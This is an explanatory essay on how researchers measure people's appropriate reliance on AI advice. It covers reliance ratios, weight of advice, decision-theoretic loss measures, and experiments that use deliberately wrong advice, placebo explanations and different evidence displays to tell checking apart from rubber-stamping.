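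Suppose a reviewer and an AI assistant each judge the same 100 proofs as valid or invalid. Both are right on 60, only the reviewer is right on 10, only the AI is right on 20, and both are wrong on 10. The reviewer alone scores 70 and the AI scores 80. If the reviewer then sees the AI's verdicts and keeps every answer the AI agrees with, their final score is 60, plus however many of the AI's 20 correct corrections they accept, plus however many of its 10 wrong ones they reject.

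| What the reviewer does | Good corrections accepted, of 20 | Bad corrections resisted, of 10 | RAIR | RSR | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the AI | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 70 |
| Always follows the AI | 20 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Chooses, with some success | 12 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 80 |
| Chooses, with more success | 16 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 84 |

Reviewers with equal accuracy can behave in opposite ways. One who always follows the AI scores 80, and so does one who accepts 12 good corrections and resists 8 bad ones. Only the second reviewer achieves complementarity, because the 8 bad corrections they resist outnumber the 4 good ones they refuse.

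A high value of one ratio means little without the other. On yes-or-no questions, someone who follows the AI in a random 30 per cent of disagreements will have an RAIR of about 0.3 and an RSR of about 0.7. The two ratios add up to about 1 for anyone who follows the AI at random, whatever the percentage. A sum well above 1, such as the 1.4 in the third row, is evidence that the person can tell good advice from bad.

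Schemmer and colleagues' own results show why this check is useful. They recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and paid a bonus for each correct answer. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with advice from a model. The model was normally right 86 per cent of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the model's verdict, and the other also saw which words had influenced it.

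| | Verdict only | Verdict and highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Participants in the first group switched after 28.1 per cent of the wrong advice, giving an RSR of 71.9 per cent, and after 29.6 per cent of the right advice. The researchers read the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the similar switching rates suggest that participants were mostly reluctant to change their minds. The group that saw highlighted words did better, switching after 38.9 per cent of the right advice and 30.5 per cent of the wrong. The difference in RAIR between the groups was borderline statistically significant, and neither group achieved complementarity.

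Explanations can also move the two ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. Reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look beneficial and hidden the fall in RSR. The estimates were imprecise, and the fall in RSR could be anywhere from 1.0 to 24.6 per cent.

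A single score for appropriate reliance can mislead in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 per cent) as without them (40.0 per cent), and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. If most of an AI's advice is right, anything that makes people follow it more often will raise a combined score.

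### What the ratios miss

Both ratios leave out cases in which the person and the AI both start out wrong. Suppose the experimenter asks a reviewer where a proof fails. The reviewer first suspects Lemma 3, and the assistant points to Lemma 5. But the assistant's explanation mentions the limit of the sequence of functions, which leads the reviewer to recheck Lemma 2 and find the error there. If this happened on 4 of the 10 proofs that both initially got wrong, the reviewer in the third row of the first table would score 84 instead of 80, but the ratios would still be 0.6 and 0.8.

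Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because they regard them as collaboration, not reliance. Ferrario and colleagues similarly hold that in a reliance relationship the final answer must be either the person's or the AI's, whereas complementarity also allows a third answer that comes out of the exchange. For a study of reasoning, this third answer may be the most interesting outcome, since the person can't have copied it from the AI's verdict.

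The ratios also don't show when a person keeps a right answer but now has a better reason for it. The reviewer who had always distrusted Lemma 2 and now understands why it fails had the right verdict before and after, and the assistant agreed with it, so the case doesn't enter either ratio. When the advice is wrong, as with Lemma 5, one reviewer may look up the assumption on the first page and see that the criticism fails, while another keeps the old verdict out of stubbornness. Both raise their RSR equally. Confidence ratings help only a little, since people may become more confident just because the AI agreed with them. Telling the two reviewers apart requires other evidence, such as a record of what each checked.

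Comparing the ratios of different people is also risky. In the hotel experiment, each participant saw eight pieces of right advice and eight of wrong advice. Since people began at little better than chance, each ratio was based on only about four cases per person. The cases also differ from person to person. A strong reviewer's remaining mistakes tend to be on hard proofs, where good advice is harder to recognise, so a lower RAIR needn't mean that they handle advice worse.

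### Numerical estimates

When the answer is a number, a person can move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers measure how far with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone values a house at $500,000, sees the AI's estimate of $700,000 and settles on $600,000, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first answer, and 1 means they adopted the AI's figure. The weight is undefined when the first answer equals the advice. The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down, which would give 2 for this example.

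How much weight a person should give advice depends on how good the advice is. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites Bailey and colleagues for the view that a rational person would move about 50 per cent of the way towards outside advice. That is correct when the two estimates are equally good and their errors are unrelated. More generally, suppose the person's errors have variance *v* and the AI's have variance *w*. If the errors are unrelated and neither estimate tends to be too high or too low, the best weight on the AI is *v*/(*v* + *w*). If the AI's errors are typically half as large as the person's, *w* is a quarter of *v* and the best weight is 0.8. The pathology study found a shift of more than 50 per cent, which could be sensible with a good AI. But its supplementary analyses found that people moved towards the AI's predictions regardless of how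 accurate the system was, which is harder to defend.

According to research that *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews, people often discount advice more heavily the further it is from their first judgement, although clinicians have moved towards algorithmic estimates even when they strongly disagreed with them. An experiment may therefore find a low weight on advice partly because the AI's answers happened to be far from the participants' own.

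The method of averaging can also change the result. Suppose a person fully adopts the advice in one round, where it differs from their forecast by 10 units, and ignores it in another, where it differs by 100. The weights for the two rounds are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5. If the researcher instead fits a single weight to both rounds by least squares, the round with the larger gap has much more influence, and the weight is about 0.01. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes this difference between pooled and averaged measures. Its pooled weights for forecasts were 0.65 for advice from a company's AI, 0.55 for a personal AI and 0.55 for a human expert. The uncertainty interval for the company's AI ran from 0.42 to 0.79, so these numbers are weak evidence that people favoured it.

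An average of 0.5 may also not describe any individual participant. Everyone might have moved halfway, or half the participants might have adopted the advice while the other half ignored it. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found a similar split in people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy. Its 240 participants used an AI over 7,200 trials, learned each time whether it had been right, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. On average, the ratings moved about half as far as a standard statistical rule for updating beliefs would imply (a slope of 0.494). But 67.3 per cent of the ratings didn't change at all, and among those that did, the slope was 0.949, close to the full amount. Biswas and colleagues caution that an unchanged rating may hide a small change of mind or reflect rounding. Likewise, someone who repeats a house price after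 seeing the AI's may have changed their mind slightly or rounded their answer.

### Following too often and following on the wrong cases

Guo and colleagues propose measuring how often people follow an AI separately from how well they choose when to follow it. They use decision theory (the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty) to calculate how much a person's score drops from following the AI too often or too rarely, and how much it drops from choosing poorly when to follow it.

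They consider only the cases where the person's own answer and the AI's differ, and define the reliance level as the share of these in which the person goes with the AI. They then imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and must choose one of them. The framework compares four scores:

- R₀, the baseline, is the score from always following whichever of the two is more accurate overall.
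- R, the benchmark, is the rational decision-maker's score.
- Rₘ is the rational decision-maker's score when they have to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- B is the real person's score.

The loss from relying at the wrong rate is (R − Rₘ)/(R − R₀). The loss from failing to tell good advice from bad, which Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss, is (Rₘ − B)/(R − R₀).

In the example of 100 proofs, R₀ is 80. Suppose the papers contain enough information to settle every disagreement, so that R is 90. The reviewer who accepts 12 good corrections and 2 bad ones follows the AI in 14 of the 30 disagreements. A rational decision-maker who also followed the AI in 14 disagreements would accept only good corrections and score 84. The reviewer therefore loses all 10 points available above the baseline, 6 by following the AI too seldom and 4 by choosing the wrong cases.

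| Reviewer | Follows the AI in | B | Rₘ | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 30 of 30 | 80 | 80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Accepts 12 good and 2 bad | 14 of 30 | 80 | 84 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Accepts 16 good and 2 bad | 18 of 30 | 84 | 88 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The first two reviewers are equally accurate, but the first should follow the AI less often, while the second should follow it more often and choose better which advice to follow. The first reviewer follows the AI every time, so the framework has no choices on which to judge them. The zero in the first row therefore doesn't show that they can tell good advice from bad.

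Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI scored higher than either did alone, but adding explanations did not improve their scores further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Persuading participants to trust the AI less would therefore have raised their scores very little.

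Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment was a poor test of complementarity because the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained only slightly from consulting them. People who were told the AI's accuracy lost about as much by following it too often or too rarely as people who saw a heatmap of influential words, but they were better at choosing when to follow it.

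These estimates depend on what the rational decision-maker is assumed to know. When every case is a different text, researchers have no repeated cases to estimate how likely the AI was to be right. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treat the outcomes in the experiment as known. This nearly gives the rational decision-maker the correct answers, which makes real people look worse at judging advice. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a more cautious benchmark, and report that their conclusions held.

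In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of loss in ten datasets, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people on tasks that included skin cancer, colonoscopy images and deepfake videos. When the AI contradicted a person, the person adopted its answer 34 per cent of the time if the AI was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. People therefore had a limited ability to tell good corrections from bad ones. They also followed the AI too seldom, since it was right in 77 per cent of all cases.

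Berger and colleagues compared this with a form of hybridization, in which a person and the AI judge each case separately and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides the cases where they disagree. In their simulations, hybridization was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47 per cent of those where it was wrong. The procedure needs a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Because people get no advice, they don't have to judge whether it is right, but they also have no chance to learn from the AI.

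### How 22 studies measured appropriate reliance

In April 2026, Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 peer-reviewed studies that measured appropriate reliance from people's behaviour. They found that the studies did this in three ways. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which is based only on whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice in their final answers. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' view, which also takes into account the answers people gave before the advice. Two used the dominance view, which is based on whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

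Rates of over-reliance from studies that use different views are not comparable, because the views classify the same case differently. If a reviewer and the AI both call a faulty proof valid from the start, and the reviewer keeps that answer, the traditional view counts the case as over-reliance even though the advice changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues' view leaves the case out, and the dominance view labels it "detrimental reliance". The dominance view also uses the term "beneficial over-reliance" when a person abandons a wrong answer for the AI's right one, which most other researchers would call appropriate reliance.

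Twenty of the 22 studies used a sequential design and four used a concurrent one; some used both. The review's inclusion criteria probably contributed to this imbalance, because they excluded studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. About half of the included studies used the two ratios, which require an answer recorded before the advice.

Twenty studies also relied on novices, mostly paid online workers, and in about 45 per cent the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. A novice who can't tell a fake hotel review from a real one has little basis for judging advice about it, so poor discrimination in these experiments may be better evidence of the participants' knowledge of the task than of how experts handle AI.

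In the review, seven studies of attempts to improve reliance reported positive effects, five reported negative effects and six reported no explicit effect. The measures that helped included making people think before they see the advice and offering a second opinion. Example-based explanations, feature-based explanations and displays of the AI's uncertainty made no difference in the studies the review lists. These counts don't reflect how large the effects were or how many people took part, and the negative group includes conditions such as task difficulty that aren't meant to improve reliance.

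Nearly all of these measures assume that advice is either right or wrong and that a person either accepts or rejects it. Raees and Papangelis note that generative AI output often has no fixed ground truth, and that few researchers have worked out how to measure reliance on it. A chatbot's comment on a proof may contain a sound point about Lemma 2 and a false one about Lemma 5, and the reviewer may accept one and reject the other, or rewrite both. An experimenter would have to score each claim separately before calculating either ratio.

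## Telling checking apart from rubber-stamping and ignoring

A reviewer who switches to the assistant's verdict on Lemma 2 may have tested the counterexample or may have accepted the verdict without checking. The reliance ratios count both as accepting correct advice. To distinguish them, an experimenter can vary something that would affect only a person who checks, such as whether the advice is correct or whether its explanation makes sense. The experimenter can also record what the person does before answering.

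### What each behaviour predicts

Suppose a reviewer and an assistant each judge 70 per cent of proofs correctly. Out of 100 proofs, the assistant judges 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and the reviewer alone would get 70 per cent of each group right.

| Behaviour | Correct where the advice is right, of 70 | Correct where the advice is wrong, of 30 | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 49 | 21 | 70 |
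| Rubber-stamps | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Ignores the advice | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Checks the advice | 63 | 21 | 84 |

Rubber-stamping gains 21 correct answers and loses 21, so a study that reported only the average would find no effect. Anyone who accepts every answer ends up as accurate as the AI. If the AI's accuracy is *q* and the person's accuracy alone is *h*, the average effect of rubber-stamping is *q* − *h*. When experimenters choose how much of the advice will be wrong, they also set *q*, so the average effect depends partly on that choice.

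People sometimes check a false criticism and still accept it, so real checking is less reliable than in the table. A small loss on wrong advice is consistent with checking, but a loss close to what people would suffer if they accepted all the advice suggests rubber-stamping.

A study can tell checking, rubber-stamping and ignoring apart only if it includes both right and wrong advice. Checking and rubber-stamping both raise accuracy when all the advice is right, while checking and ignoring both leave accuracy unchanged when all of it is wrong.

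### Deliberately wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people a mix of right and wrong advice on puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

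In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven puzzles in a laboratory. Of these, 121 worked without AI and the rest could consult GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions set GPT-4o at random to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. People without AI got 45.8 per cent right. Those with access got 71.0 per cent right on puzzles where the AI was set to give the right answer and 31.5 per cent on puzzles where it was set to give the wrong one. Those two figures average about 51 per cent, which on its own would look like a modest benefit.

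Participants opened the assistant on about half the puzzles. If they had accepted everything it told them, and had scored 45.8 per cent on the puzzles where they didn't open it, they would have got about 75 per cent right when its advice was right and 22 per cent when it was wrong. The actual results are much closer to those figures than to the 45.8 per cent expected if they had ignored the advice. But participants who consulted the AI rejected 20.2 per cent of its wrong answers and only 7.3 per cent of its right ones, so some of them were probably checking.

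People followed wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time, but this figure overstates how often they deferred to the AI, because many would have given the same wrong answer anyway. Nobody recorded participants' answers before they saw the advice. Shaw and Nave call the acceptance of wrong answers "cognitive surrender", but their data don't show whether a participant skipped the rationale or read it and found it convincing. Access to the AI also raised average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 per cent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

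### Questions the AI nearly always got wrong

Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, a 2026 preprint. They asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could decline to answer any question. People rarely write about such details online, and the AI advice, which came from the model Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

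In the first experiment, people without AI withheld an answer on 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult the AI. In a replication with pre-recorded wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. Across the unpaid conditions in which the researchers scored accuracy, people were right 27.5 per cent of the time without AI and 9.2 per cent with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants' confidence rose from 29.6 out of 100 without AI to 75.9 with it, and paid participants' rose from 37.7 to 73.5.

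Participants in the paid conditions earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. One experiment had 843 participants, and those in the paid conditions saw a reminder of this rule with every question. The table gives the results, with the share of wrong answers calculated by subtraction.

| Condition | Withheld | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
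| Alone, unpaid | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| With AI, unpaid | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| Alone, paid | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| With AI, paid | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Paid participants consulted the AI on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for unpaid participants, and were right more often when they had access to it. But under the payment rule, those with access would still have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for paid participants without AI and nothing for someone who declined every time. The AI's effect on withholding was about as large with payment as without it.

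The unpaid participants with AI gave more answers than those without it but fewer right ones, so the AI must have replaced some right answers that people would otherwise have given, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. Capraro told IBM's online magazine, Think, that this looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether".

Because the researchers chose questions on which the AI fails, good answers from the AI can't explain why people stopped saying "I don't know". But people weren't necessarily foolish to trust it. They had no feedback and didn't know how the questions had been chosen, and believing a chatbot about films may serve them well elsewhere. An AI that was right on more than about 28 per cent of these questions would have raised the accuracy even of people who copied every answer. When the researchers tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed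 the hardest question but were often right on the others.

The 9.2 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often people go wrong with AI in ordinary use. The experiments also don't show whether people stop withholding answers when the AI is usually right. Participants had little to check, since a claim about the colour of a turtle comes with no argument. Someone who rejected the AI's answer may have remembered the film, searched for it online or distrusted AI in general, and the researchers didn't record which.

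### Faulty and empty explanations

An experimenter can show reviewers a correct verdict with a faulty explanation. Suppose the assistant correctly says that Lemma 2 fails, but gives as its counterexample the powers of x on the interval from 0 to one half, where the limit has no jump. A reviewer who checks the example will reject it, but may then find a valid one and reach the same verdict as a reviewer who accepted the assistant's verdict without reading the explanation. The experimenter therefore has to ask reviewers for their reasons as well as their verdicts.

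*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of AI help in judging tutors' feedback, summarises earlier research on correct AI decisions paired with flawed explanations. Most participants didn't immediately doubt the decision and instead tried to reconcile the explanation with it. They were more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations conflicted. People can notice such a conflict without knowing much about the subject, so noticing it is an easier test than noticing a single plausible mistake.

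A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but no useful content. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared placebo explanations, useful explanations and no explanations among online workers solving chess puzzles. When a participant chose a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the best one. The placebo group might then read "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew. The group with useful explanations might read "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning that the pawn attacks both pieces at once. Everyone then solved more puzzles to test whether they had learned the tactic.

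*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), a follow-up, reports that people who received the useful explanations did significantly better on the tests than people who received placebos, so the content of the explanations affected how well people did. It also describes an earlier study of a different system, in which people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when they received placebos than when they received no explanation. Placebos give people no reason to change their minds, so the extra agreement can't have come from checking the explanation's argument.

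This makes a placebo a better comparison than no explanation. If a real explanation and an empty one persuade equally many people, the argument in the real one probably had little effect. But it is hard to establish that they persuade equally many. Shymanski and colleagues predicted that satisfaction with placebos would not differ significantly from satisfaction with useful explanations, and a small enough study will nearly always find no significant difference, whether or not one exists.

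### Why "no significant difference" does not prove ignoring

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if the advice had no effect. If the data would not be surprising, the advice may have had no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. Suppose an experimenter collects 200 answers with AI and 200 without, and 70 per cent are right in each group. The difference is zero, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −9 to +9 percentage points, so the advice could have helped or harmed people considerably.

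In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the difference in how often people overrode wrong advice with and without explanations was far from significant, but this doesn't establish that people ignored the explanations. The 95 per cent interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.69 to 1.20. People overrode wrong advice 40 per cent of the time without explanations, so the interval covers anything from a fall to roughly 32 per cent to a rise to roughly 44 per cent with them.

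In an equivalence test, the researcher assumes that the effect is large enough to matter unless the data show otherwise. Before the experiment, the researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter, say 3 percentage points. The data must then rule out both a benefit and a harm of that size or larger. The researcher usually checks this by seeing whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. In the example, each group would need about 1,300 independent answers for this to be possible, even if the observed difference were exactly zero. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing when the advice truly has no effect, each group would need about 4,000. The real requirement is usually higher, because several answers from the same person provide less information than the same number from different people.

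Passing the test on average accuracy would not prove that people ignored the advice, because the rubber-stamping reviewer in the table also has an average effect of zero. The researcher has to run the test separately on right and wrong advice. Even then, accuracy alone can't show that people ignored the advice. A person may have checked everything and learned nothing new, or some people may have become more accurate by following right advice while others became less accurate by moving away from it.

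### Records of what people did

Researchers can log how long a person looks at an explanation, which sources they open and which claims they verify. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), which used a sequential design, online participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. In most conditions, an explanation came with the AI's suggestion. In the second round of data collection, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong option. Of those who saw it, 87 per cent did not follow it.

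This suggests that most people hadn't closely read the explanation containing the hidden instruction, but it is weaker evidence about whether they read the explanations they needed. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed. Participants generally spent about half as long on their second answer when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

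Short reading times weren't linked to poor results either. Participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8 per cent of cases, yet their overall accuracy rose from 65.5 per cent before the advice to 72.3 per cent after it. Final answers given within two seconds were right 75.1 per cent of the time, compared with 66.8 per cent for those that took more than 20 seconds. People probably spend longer on cases they find hard, so time spent is a poor measure of checking unless the researcher compares people on the same cases.

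It also matters what people spend the time looking at. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking study where explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were deciding on but didn't significantly change their acceptance of the AI's recommendations. The paper concludes that reading the explanation replaced checking the plan. A log that recorded only time spent on explanations would have made these participants look more careful.

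Some studies ask people how they made their decision. In a fact-checking experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. They also mark what they based the decision on, such as the evidence, the AI's explanation or their own knowledge. Their answers could identify people who relied on the verdict alone, if they report their reasons accurately. Choosing to do more research shows only an intention to check, so researchers would need a record of participants' searches to know whether they did.

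### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Checking takes effort, and people have less reason to do it when the AI is usually right. Dell'Acqua models this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In a simplified version of the model, a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and checking guarantees a right decision but takes effort equivalent to 0.2. If the AI is right 75 per cent of the time, checking yields 0.8 and accepting the AI's answer unchecked yields 0.75, so the recruiter checks and is always right. If the AI is right 85 per cent of the time, accepting yields 0.85, so the recruiter stops checking and is wrong in 15 per cent of cases. The better AI leads to worse decisions, although the recruiter is acting sensibly given the effort checking takes.

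To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, which gave him ground truth. He randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was about 75 per cent, about 85 per cent or almost always accurate, and told those with AI how accurate it was. The results below cover only the last 32 applications, on which recruiters had no feedback, and exclude the near-perfect AI.

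| | No AI | AI about 75% accurate | AI about 85% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| Decisions that matched the AI's | – | 53% | 74% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent about 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one. But they spent almost as much time as recruiters with no AI, so the clearer finding is that the weaker AI made people take longer. It is uncertain what the recruiters using it did with the extra time, because they didn't open significantly more sections of the applications.

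The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with their confidence in it, but that result was only borderline significant.

Recruiters can agree with the AI without deferring to it. A recruiter who was right 72.3 per cent of the time and ignored the weaker AI completely would still have agreed with it on about 61 per cent of applications, if the recruiter's errors were unrelated to the AI's. Recruiters actually agreed with it on 53 per cent, which gives no sign that they deferred to it.

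In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the experiment, Collins (2024) points out that the better AI would have scored 85 per cent if the recruiters had accepted all its recommendations. By that standard, they interfered too much. Collins also notes that the instructions described the two AIs in different words as well as different numbers. For example, they said the better one had made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes". The wording may therefore have influenced how hard people worked.

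### Remedies that double as tests

Some changes to an AI tool are meant to make people check its advice, and how people respond to them is evidence of what they were doing before. One such change requires people to give their own answer before they see the advice. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a tool to interrupt quick acceptance. According to Spillner and colleagues' summary of Buçinca and colleagues (2021), three cognitive forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did, but participants liked them less.

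A fall in over-reliance doesn't by itself show that people began to check the advice. If they follow less wrong advice and just as much right advice, the interruption probably made them examine the advice. If they follow less of both, it may only have made them more stubborn. Committing to an answer first doesn't ensure that people read what comes next. All the participants in Spillner and colleagues' study gave a first answer, and most still missed the instruction hidden in the explanation.

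Making people ask for advice is another way to slow them down. In most of the film experiments, participants had to request the AI's answer, but in the last one it appeared automatically. Unpaid participants who had to ask withheld answers on 2 per cent of questions and were right on 11 per cent, compared with 1 and 7 per cent for those who didn't have to ask. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that having to ask did little to make people more cautious.

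A different approach is to make checking easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it. In their experiments with mazes, over-reliance depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. Fok and Weld reasoned similarly when they proposed that explanations should let people verify the answer. An experimenter could have the assistant tell two groups that Lemma 2 is false, giving one group a counterexample that takes a minute to check and the other a vague remark about rigour. If the group given checkable reasons also rejected more of the assistant's false criticisms, its members must have been able and willing to check when it took so little effort.

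Experiments with language models have since tested the effect of rewarding people for being right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after every puzzle whether their answer was correct. Among those who consulted the AI, rejection of wrong advice rose from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent, while acceptance of right advice rose from 87.6 to 92.2 per cent. If participants had simply become more reluctant to take advice, they would have accepted less of both kinds, so this is good evidence that they became better at telling right advice from wrong.

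The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which also revealed that the AI made mistakes. The improvement may not have come from checking the AI's rationale, either. The same incentives and feedback raised accuracy on a puzzle solved without AI from 42.4 to 64.2 per cent, so participants may have rejected wrong advice because they had worked out the answer themselves. Those who consulted the AI still accepted 57.7 per cent of its wrong answers.

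## Varying what the assistant shows

An AI assistant's output usually has several parts. For the reviewer, it might include a verdict on Lemma 2, the model's confidence, an argument and a passage from a textbook on convergence. The reviewer can copy a verdict without thinking, but has to work out what the textbook passage implies for the proof. Experimenters can therefore learn how people use advice by showing randomly assigned groups different parts of the same AI's output on the same cases. As in the tests for rubber-stamping, they have to score the cases the AI got right separately from those it got wrong.

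### Ten groups of fact-checkers

Jain and colleagues used this method in their fact-checking study at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label served as ground truth.

The researchers trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, to check the same sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. For a sentence about vitamin C in strawberries, it quoted one source on an adult's daily requirement (40 milligrams) and another on the amount in 100 grams of strawberries (58.8 milligrams). The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence and used its most common verdict. They took the share of usable runs that agreed with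 that verdict as its confidence.

The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of the sentences. In a first wave of the experiment, 475 people recruited online worked without the AI, though they could search the web, and individually they were right 75.1 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while the majority answer of the human raters was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Using the human majority for those 280 sentences and the AI for the other 1,638 gave an accuracy of 89.3 per cent. This hybridization required no change in anyone's reasoning.

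The second wave tested whether the AI could help people with the uncertain sentences, even though its own verdicts on them were worse than theirs. Jain and colleagues used a concurrent design and divided a pool of raters into ten groups, and an average of 72 people took part in each. One group had no help. Eight saw different combinations of the search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, and one saw a "debate" between two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts.

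| What raters saw | Right where the AI was right | Right where the AI was wrong | Right on all 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The paper gives the unassisted accuracy as both 69.3 and 67.3 per cent, but only 67.3 fits the results for right and wrong verdicts. The "about 45%" in the last row follows from the other two figures in that row.

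Adding the reasoning and verdicts made raters much more accurate where the AI was right and much less accurate where it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall gain of 2.5 points that was not statistically significant. Search results with quoted evidence were the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy. They helped less than the reasoning and verdicts where the AI was right, but did not measurably lower accuracy where it was wrong.

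Raters who saw only search results and quotations had no verdict to copy, so to answer correctly they had to decide what the quotations implied about the sentence. Their improvement is therefore better evidence of reasoning than a similar gain from a display with a verdict. The evidence is still indirect because Jain and colleagues scored only the final ratings. Some quotations may also have made the answer so obvious that raters had little to work out.

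The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. If raters responded to right and wrong output as they did in the table, the display with verdicts would produce more correct answers than evidence alone whenever the AI was right more than about 74 per cent of the time. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident, but on those sentences the AI by itself was more accurate than the people it was helping.

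Raters were 68.7 per cent accurate when they saw search results without the selected quotations, and 64.9 per cent accurate when they saw the debate. Neither figure differed significantly from their accuracy without assistance, whether the AI was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored these displays. The debate contained twice as much text as the next longest display, and nobody had trained the model to argue for both sides. But raters spent the most time per sentence when they saw search results alone, so they may have read the results without finding them useful.

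### How firm the differences are

The evidence display did best, but its advantage is less certain than it looks. Its improvement over no assistance had a p-value of 0.023, in one of nine comparisons with the same unassisted group. If none of the nine displays had any effect, the chance of at least one p-value this low could be as high as 21 per cent. The evidence display was also significantly better than only two of the other eight, the debate and the one that gave a verdict with a confidence score.

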